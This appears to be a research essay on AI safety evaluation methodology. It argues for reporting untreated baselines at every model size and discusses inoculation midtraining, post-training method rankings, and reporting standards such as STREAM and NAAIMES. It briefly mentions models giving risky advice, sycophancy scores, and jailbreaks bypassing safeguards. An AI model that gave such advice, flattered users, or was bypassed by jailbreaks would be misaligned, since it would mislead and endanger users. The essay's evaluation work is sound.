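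A reader could conclude that inoculation midtraining works best in medium-sized models. But O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the amount and type of midtraining data for the 120B model and then used the same choices at the other sizes. The measured effect at any size is

measured effect = best achievable effect − loss from unsuitable settings

The researchers had worked to make the loss small at 120B, but its size at 30B and 550B is unknown. The measured effect could therefore peak at 120B even if the technique can work equally well at all three sizes.

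Unsuitable settings can weaken a technique considerably. In a separate series of 120B models, O'Brien and colleagues changed only the amount of inoculation data. The technique had little effect with 10 million tokens. It worked best with 300 million, when risky advice appeared in 26% of tests, but that rate rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. If a 30B model needs a different amount, using the 300 million tokens chosen for the 120B model would put it at a disadvantage.

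This series also gives a rough idea of how much results vary when midtraining is repeated. Its 300-million-token model was a repeat of the main experiment with newly drawn documents, and it gave risky advice in 26% of tests, compared with 21% for the original. The study's error bars don't include this variation because they come from five versions of the fine-tuning data, not from repeated midtraining.

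The evidence supports O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion that settings optimised at one model size may not work at another. It is still unknown whether the technique itself is weaker at sizes other than 120B. To find out, researchers would need to tune every model size a similar amount and choose the settings using different tests from those used to report the results.

Even at 120B, the benefit depended heavily on the test prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model it was in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word, it gave risky advice in 51% of tests, about as often as the same-prompt model did with a standard prompt. Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, led to risky advice less often than any version of the new technique and did about as well on the broader tests.

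### Rankings of training methods

Developers often use small models to choose between training methods. This can fail if the methods' effects change at different rates as models get larger. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows each method's gain in percentage points over the untreated model. IPO, KTO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that learn from preferences with a different training objective.

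| Method | Gain at 1.5B | Gain at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| IPO | 21.1 | 5.5 |
| KTO | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 17.9 | 8.0 |
| SimPO | 7.5 | 10.0 |

From 1.5B to 7B, supervised fine-tuning went from best to worst and SimPO from worst to best. The untreated model scored 31.2% at 1.5B and 75.8% at 7B, so the larger model had much less room to improve. That helps explain why most gains shrank, but not why the order reversed.

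Answer format may explain much of SimPO's 9.4-point lead over the supervised model at 7B. Li's main grader accepted only answers in the expected form. With a more flexible grader, SimPO's score falls 4.9 points to about 80.9% and the supervised model's rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%, which reduces the lead to 0.6 points. At this size, SimPO seems to have taught the required format better without making the model much better at mathematics.

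There are other reasons for caution. Li started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, so the "untreated" models had already been through post-training. Li also trained all the parameters of the smaller models, but at 7B used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At 3B, where Li tried both methods, the choice made little difference. But the untreated 3B model scored only 10.7% with the strict grader, compared with 62.9% with the flexible one, so the 3B scores mostly measured format and are a weak check on whether the training method matters.

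A form of reinforcement learning scored highest at 1.5B, with 58.0%. Li did not run it at 3B or 7B, so its rank at those sizes is unknown. The differences between methods also nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems. The study gives developers a reason to recheck a small-model ranking at the size they plan to use, but it provides little evidence about which method they should choose for alignment.

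### Side effects on creative writing

Untreated baselines can also show whether a technique's side effects change with model size. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* compares the next sentence of a published story with one a language model writes from the same point. The model then scores both sentences for surprisal, which is higher when the words are less probable given the preceding text. A ratio of 2 means the published sentence has twice the surprisal of the model's sentence.

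The table shows the median ratios for stories from *The New Yorker*. The last column is the percentage by which instruction tuning raised the ratio.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
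| Gemma 3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

As described earlier, the gap in base models hardly changes with size, while tuning adds less to it in larger models. In Gemma 3, however, the added gap stopped shrinking after 12B. In OLMo 2, most of the drop in the added gap came between 7B and 13B. Those two models had the same supervised training data, so the revised data used at 32B can't explain that drop.

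Factors other than size also influenced the result, and the developer's recipe may matter more than size. Tuning changed the ratio very little in Llama 3.1 8B (2.17 to 2.13) and Mistral Small 24B (2.12 to 2.07). Someone who had tested only the OLMo and Gemma families might have concluded that instruction tuning always causes a large loss in models of about 8B.

The surprisal ratio is biased because a model gives high probability to sentences it has just written. The study therefore puts more weight on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the earlier story raises the probability of the next sentence. By this measure, models rely on the earlier story more than professional writers do. Tuning widened this gap in both OLMo families, again by less at larger sizes. In Gemma 3, tuning slightly narrowed the gap at 4B on *The New Yorker* stories but widened it at 27B. When PMI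 is measured only where the next word is especially uncertain, the gap that tuning added in OLMo 3 was larger at 32B than at 7B.

It is less certain whether any of this makes the stories worse. Higher surprisal correlated only weakly with higher scores from an automatic judge of writing quality, averaging 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' own.

### Resemblance to human behaviour

Psychology researchers sometimes use language models to predict how people will behave in an experiment. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well base and post-trained models do this. They call the match between a model's predictions and people's responses, including their mistakes, "behavioral alignment". This is different from making a model behave as its developers intend.

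The researchers collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They gave each model the transcript of a participant's session and measured the probability it assigned to each response the participant gave. In almost every comparison, across sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training in reasoning.

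Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' most probable answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. More extreme probabilities, which fail to reflect how much people vary, may explain part of why post-trained models predict people worse, but they would not change how often the most probable answer matches. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. In reasoning, developers may partly want this, since a model trained to give correct answers will be worse at predicting a common human error.

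The gap also widened in newer generations of Qwen. For instruction tuning, the average effect was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. Comparing only the post-trained models would have mixed these two opposite trends. Newer generations also differ in their data and training methods, so this growth is not evidence of an effect of size. But a baseline from an older generation can mislead even when the model size is the same.

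Post-training can also make models better at this task. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

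## What papers should report, what it costs, and the case against requiring it

Many of the results above depend on details that a paper can easily leave out, such as whether the researchers adjusted a technique's settings separately for each model size. One table with an entry for every size can hold most of them.

### A minimal results table

The invented entry below is for the 8B model in the earlier example. In a real paper, these fields would be columns, with one row for each model size.

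| Field | Entry for the 8B model |
|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion parameters |
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10^22 operations in pretraining, 4.8 × 10^18 in each fine-tuning run |
| Exact checkpoint | Both models start from the released base model (with its file hash), saved after midtraining, in which 2% of tokens were instructions |
| Control type | Baseline-trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary conversation |
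| Elicitation | Same template, examples and grader for both; the grader could read 98% of untreated and 99% of treated answers |
| Untreated score | 60% |
| Treated score | 75% |
| Technique effect | +15 points |
| 95% interval | +10 to +20 points |
| Number of runs | Three training runs of each model, 500 test prompts |
| Tuning effort | Six settings for each model at this size, compared on separate prompts |

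The interval covers errors from both the prompts and the training runs. If the technique fixes 20% of the prompts and breaks 5%, the prompts contribute a standard error of 2.1 points. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging three runs of each model leaves a standard error of 1.6 points from training. The combined standard error is 2.7 points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published guidance on intervals for benchmark scores. NIST tested generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can treat test questions as a sample from a larger set, on results from 22 language models. It found that the mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

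The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators called *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends always grading different models' answers in the same way, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. A base model and a chat model, for example, often need different prompts. Researchers who use different prompts should report each model's score with both prompts, so that readers can see how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

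The table should include tuning effort because reporting the best of many settings raises a score by luck. Suppose six settings work equally well and their measured scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the six will score about 2.5 points above their average. If researchers try six settings for the treated model and one for the control, they will report an effect of about 2.5 points for a technique that does nothing. Retesting the chosen setting with new prompts and new training runs removes this advantage.

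NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of a test's questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. Under that rule, if the 500 prompts in the table were kept for the final result, the full set would have roughly 1,700 to 2,500. A team with only 500 prompts might keep 125 for the final result, and the standard error due to the prompts would double to 4.3 points. But the network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share, so a team with a large test can keep more of it for the final result.

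### What the baselines cost

When researchers apply a post-training technique to an existing base model, the raw baseline requires only an evaluation. Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, a third of what training takes per token. If each of the 500 prompts and its answer come to 1,500 tokens, testing the 8B base model takes 1.2 × 10^16 operations, or one four-hundredth of a single fine-tuning run. The difference in price is smaller because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. The larger burden may be the researchers' time, since they have to find a prompt that makes the base model's answers readable.

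A baseline-trained counterpart also needs its own fine-tuning. The three control runs in the table take 1.4 × 10^19 operations, about 0.015% of the compute used to pretrain the base model. This is trivial for the company that trained the base model, but it doubles the training bill for a university team that downloaded the model for free. Control runs that use reinforcement learning can take much more compute, because the model has to write many long answers during training.

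Techniques that change the pretraining data cost the most to test, because each control is another pretraining run. At the largest size, the control costs as much as the treated model. The smaller controls can be surprisingly cheap. If each model is a third the size of the next one up, and compute grows with the square of size, then each control costs a ninth as much as the next. As a share of the largest run, all the smaller controls together cost

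1/9 + 1/81 + 1/729 + … = 1/8 = 12.5%

If neighbouring model sizes differ by a factor of k and compute grows as size to the power p, the smaller controls together use at most 1/(k^p − 1) times the compute of the largest run.

| Factor between sizes | Compute grows with size squared | Compute grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |

The middle column applies when developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, and the last column applies when every model gets the same number of tokens, as in Askell and colleagues' series.

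Suppose a team had planned to train only one large treated model, at a cost of C. If sizes are a factor of three apart and compute grows with the square of size, adding treated and untreated models at every smaller size would raise the cost to 1.25C. Adding an untreated large model would raise it to 2.25C. That control is the most expensive, but it is the one that shows what the technique does for the model the team plans to use.

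Teams can reduce the cost by comparing several treatments with the same untreated series. Rathi and Radford did this for document filtering and two kinds of token filtering. If all four series cost the same, the untreated one added a third to the cost of the treated models, whereas a separate untreated series for each treatment would have doubled it. Other groups can also use a published untreated series, provided they use the same architecture, data and training settings.

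If a team can't afford the large control, it could predict its score from the smaller untreated models. But any error in the prediction changes the estimated effect of the technique by the same amount. In the earlier example, the effect at 70B was 8 points, so overestimating the untreated score by 4 points would halve the estimate. The team should label such a figure as a prediction and claim a measured effect only at the sizes where it ran controls.

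### Who can supply the untreated scores

A company that trains a chat model has almost always had a base version of it, so it can test that version if it kept the checkpoint. It can also publish the score without releasing the model. When an OpenAI employee gave the GPT-4 base model's sycophancy score in a blog comment, readers got a useful baseline for a model they couldn't download. Publishing a score is far less risky than releasing a model's weights (its parameters), because anyone can retrain or misuse released weights and the company usually can't undo the release.

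But a score is hard to check without the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Prompts and settings could explain many of these differences, but the differences could easily hide a technique's effect of a few points. A company that publishes an untreated score should therefore also publish the prompts, the settings and, if possible, the model's answers.

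For sensitive tests, a company could let an outside body check the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. When details are too dangerous to publish, it suggests that developers share them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in their report. The same arrangement could work for a base model that a company doesn't want to release.

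Outsiders can measure the baselines of open models themselves, as De Marez and colleagues did for 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. But they can test only the models that developers release. Binz and colleagues note that the latest generations of Qwen have no base models in the larger sizes. The model that best predicted people's responses in their study was Qwen2.5-72B, from an older generation, and nobody outside the company can test whether a newer base model of that size would do better.

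Most open releases also contain only a base model and a finished chat model. Outsiders need checkpoints from the stages in between, like those released for OLMo 2, to isolate the effect of one post-training technique.

### What developers publish

Some developers have published scores from before and after applying safety measures. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied this 2024 reasoning model, gave "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" scores. The version with safety measures scored higher on two of the chemical and biological tests, although those measures should, if anything, lower scores. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to be helpful without safety limits may damage its abilities.

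A pre-mitigation score is therefore not always an untreated baseline in the sense used here, because the model may already have had a lot of post-training, some of it to remove refusals. The score is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the developer's safety measures, but not the effect of everything done after pretraining.

Reports on newer models have also left out details that readers need to interpret such comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three gave some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. According to the study, documentation of elicitation conditions is one of the weaker areas across the industry.

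Reuel and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale, with 96.5% of the results they examined lacking at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. When developers and outside groups had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. These findings concern reporting in general, so they don't show how often system cards in 2026 include untreated scores on alignment tests.

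### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM is the recent standard closest to the proposal. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the exact model version, list the safety measures that were active, describe the elicitation, and give an interval and the number of runs. They write that developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards. A separate item covers results under major changes to the test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, but developers can satisfy it by explaining why they ran no such tests.

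STREAM also has a section on baselines, but these are usually human experts' scores, which help readers judge how capable a model is. A developer could meet every item in the standard without testing an untreated model. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to other subjects would be fairly easy.

The 2026 guide from NAAIMES likewise asks evaluators to record the model version, whether safeguards were on or off, every change to the elicitation, and the uncertainty. It suggests considering human or AI baselines for comparison, but does not ask for an untreated version of the same model. The guide mostly covers capability tests. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of safeguards, and the interpretation of results, the areas where an untreated baseline would be most useful for alignment research.

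The guide builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and described the practices as voluntary in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The EU has a stronger provision in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a study's design supports its conclusion about cause. A regulator could argue that a claim about a safety technique lacks internal validity without a control, but that would be an interpretation of a general rule.

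Reuel and colleagues propose a more permissive reporting framework, which organises 730 recommendations from 52 papers and includes a group of items on pilots and baselines. They don't require evaluators to fill in every field, because checklists take a lot of work and developers have often ignored them. Other fields already have several checklists, such as TRIPOD-LLM (19 items, for medical studies that use language models) and REFORMS (32 items, for science that uses machine learning). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, recommends building its own checklist, VERSIO-AI, into existing ones where possible. Researchers would probably also be more likely to report untreated baselines if the item were added to a checklist they already use.

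### Whether the norm would last

Ren and colleagues doubt that reporting norms can prevent safetywashing and cite the drift in research on corrupted images described earlier. They expect strong pressure to break such norms on any popular safety test whose scores improve with capability, because the easiest way to get a better score is to build a more capable model.

The history of BBQ, the test of stereotypes, supports their argument. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, but it also has a disambiguated version in which the text contains the answer. BBQ's creators included this version for comparison. It mostly tests reading comprehension, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with general capability. Ren and colleagues report that major developers, including Google DeepMind, have nevertheless presented scores on this version as evidence of safety.

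Norms do sometimes work, though. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers commonly hold the model constant when they study how to detect inputs unlike its training data.

A rule about untreated baselines might also be easier to enforce than a rule about how to use a benchmark, because a reviewer can see when a column is missing. But the comparison could still be unfair, because researchers benefit from a low baseline and can get one by putting little effort into the untreated model's prompt. Chandak and colleagues found suspiciously low starting scores in reinforcement learning papers that already reported baselines. A requirement would therefore need to cover elicitation and tuning effort as well as the score. It still couldn't stop a company from quoting only the treated score in an announcement.

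### Decorrelated benchmarks and statistical adjustment

Ren and colleagues would rather design benchmarks that control for capability, as RMS calibration error largely does. Such benchmarks are useful even for comparing closed models from different companies, when outsiders can't access the untreated versions.

But such benchmarks are hard to make. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a test of language understanding, and alters them with typos, changed words and other tricks meant to fool a model. Scores on the altered questions have a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the changes did not separate robustness from general ability.

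Comparing a matched pair of models, one treated and one untreated, isolates the technique's effect. Benchmark scores alone can't show what caused a difference between two models, even if they don't correlate with capability. Developers also can't replace every benchmark that does correlate with capability, because some important properties, such as dangerous knowledge, are closely connected to what a model knows.

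Statistical adjustment is a cheaper alternative. A researcher collects public scores for many models and fits a line,

expected safety score = a + b × capabilities score

then treats a model's distance from the line as the part of its safety that capability doesn't explain. Suppose the slope b is 4 points. An older model has a capabilities score of 1 and a safety score of 60, and its successor has 3 and 75. The successor gained 15 points, of which the line predicts 8, so 7 remain. If models typically lie about 6 points from the line, the difference between two such distances has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and a remainder of 7 could easily be chance.

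The slope is also hard to interpret. If more capable models have had more safety training, the slope includes the effect of that training, and the adjustment subtracts some of the progress it was supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues found that the relationship between safety and capability differed between developers, so one line may not fit all of them.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can measure | Main weakness |
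|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated benchmark | A measure that doesn't follow capability | Safety differences between models, including closed ones | Doesn't show which change caused a difference |
| Statistical adjustment | Public scores for many models | How far a model is from the score its capability predicts | The line may include the effect of earlier safety training |
| Paired baselines | An untreated model at every size | The technique's effect at each size | Needs access to the models, and sometimes expensive training |

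Researchers with access to the models would ideally use both a paired baseline and a measure that leaves out general ability, because a paired baseline can't fix a bad measure such as the Brier score. Statistical adjustment is most useful when outsiders have only published scores, and then mainly for finding models that deserve a closer look.

### Techniques that tie safety to scale

Ren and colleagues want to judge techniques partly by how much they make safety improve with scale, which could seem like an argument against subtracting baselines. They reason that developers will keep building more capable models anyway. If a technique made robustness improve with scale and most developers adopted it, researchers could move on to other problems.

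A single subtraction can miss this benefit. In the invented example below, two techniques have the same 15-point effect on the medium model.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Technique A | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Technique B | 55 | 65 | 80 |

Technique B's effect on safety grows with model size, from 5 points to 30. A study of only the small model would favour A, and a study of only the medium model would find the two techniques equal. With baselines at all three sizes, readers can see that the growth comes from the technique, because the untreated models don't improve with size.

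If every developer adopted technique B, statistical adjustment would attribute none of the improvement to the technique. Safety scores would rise with capability across all the models on the market, the fitted line would follow that rise, and each model would lie close to the line. The benchmark would also correlate strongly with capability, so it might look like a poor measure of safety. Paired baselines avoid these problems because they compare each model with the same model without the technique.

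For this purpose, a paper has to show both curves, since the effect can also grow because untreated models get worse.

### Absolute risk

Someone deciding whether to release a model may not care how much a technique improved it. A model that still mishandles 12% of dangerous requests may be too risky to release, whether the technique lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points or 40. This is a good reason to report the treated model's score more prominently than the technique's effect.

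Reporting the technique's effect alone can mislead. Suppose one generation of models scores 60% untreated and 80% treated, and the next scores 40% untreated and 70% treated. The technique's effect has risen from 20 to 30 points, but the released model has become less safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers compare a new model only with other models. As the comparison models become more capable, a worrying absolute level can start to look normal.

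A decision-maker can still use the untreated score to see how much the model's safety depends on the technique. Two models might each handle 95% of dangerous requests safely with the technique, but without it the first would handle 90% safely and the second 50%. If an attacker finds a way around the technique, failures could rise from 5% to about 10% in the first model and to about 50% in the second. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models without safeguards, partly because jailbreaks can bypass them.

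The best comparison for this calculation is a model that has had all the ordinary post-training but not the safety technique. A raw base model may be worse at following instructions than the model an attacker would have, so its score could understate or overstate the danger.

### Whether to make it a requirement

A strict rule would burden some research teams far more than others. A company that has just post-trained its own base model only has to run an evaluation to add the raw baseline. An academic group that pretrains models from scratch might have to choose between training a control at its largest size and testing larger models. If conferences rejected every paper without a full set of controls, some groups would probably test only small models, and the field would learn less about how techniques scale. NAAIMES acknowledges a similar problem for outside evaluators and leaves open which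 practices those with limited resources should prioritize.

STREAM lets developers either report a result or explain why it is missing, which is a workable rule for untreated baselines too. A team that explains a missing baseline should also limit its claims. Without a control at 70B, for example, it could still report the treated 70B score, but not how much the technique had improved the model. Every team might choose to explain rather than report a baseline. Reviewers could reduce that risk by accepting cost as a reason for a missing pretraining control but not for a missing evaluation of a base model the team already has.
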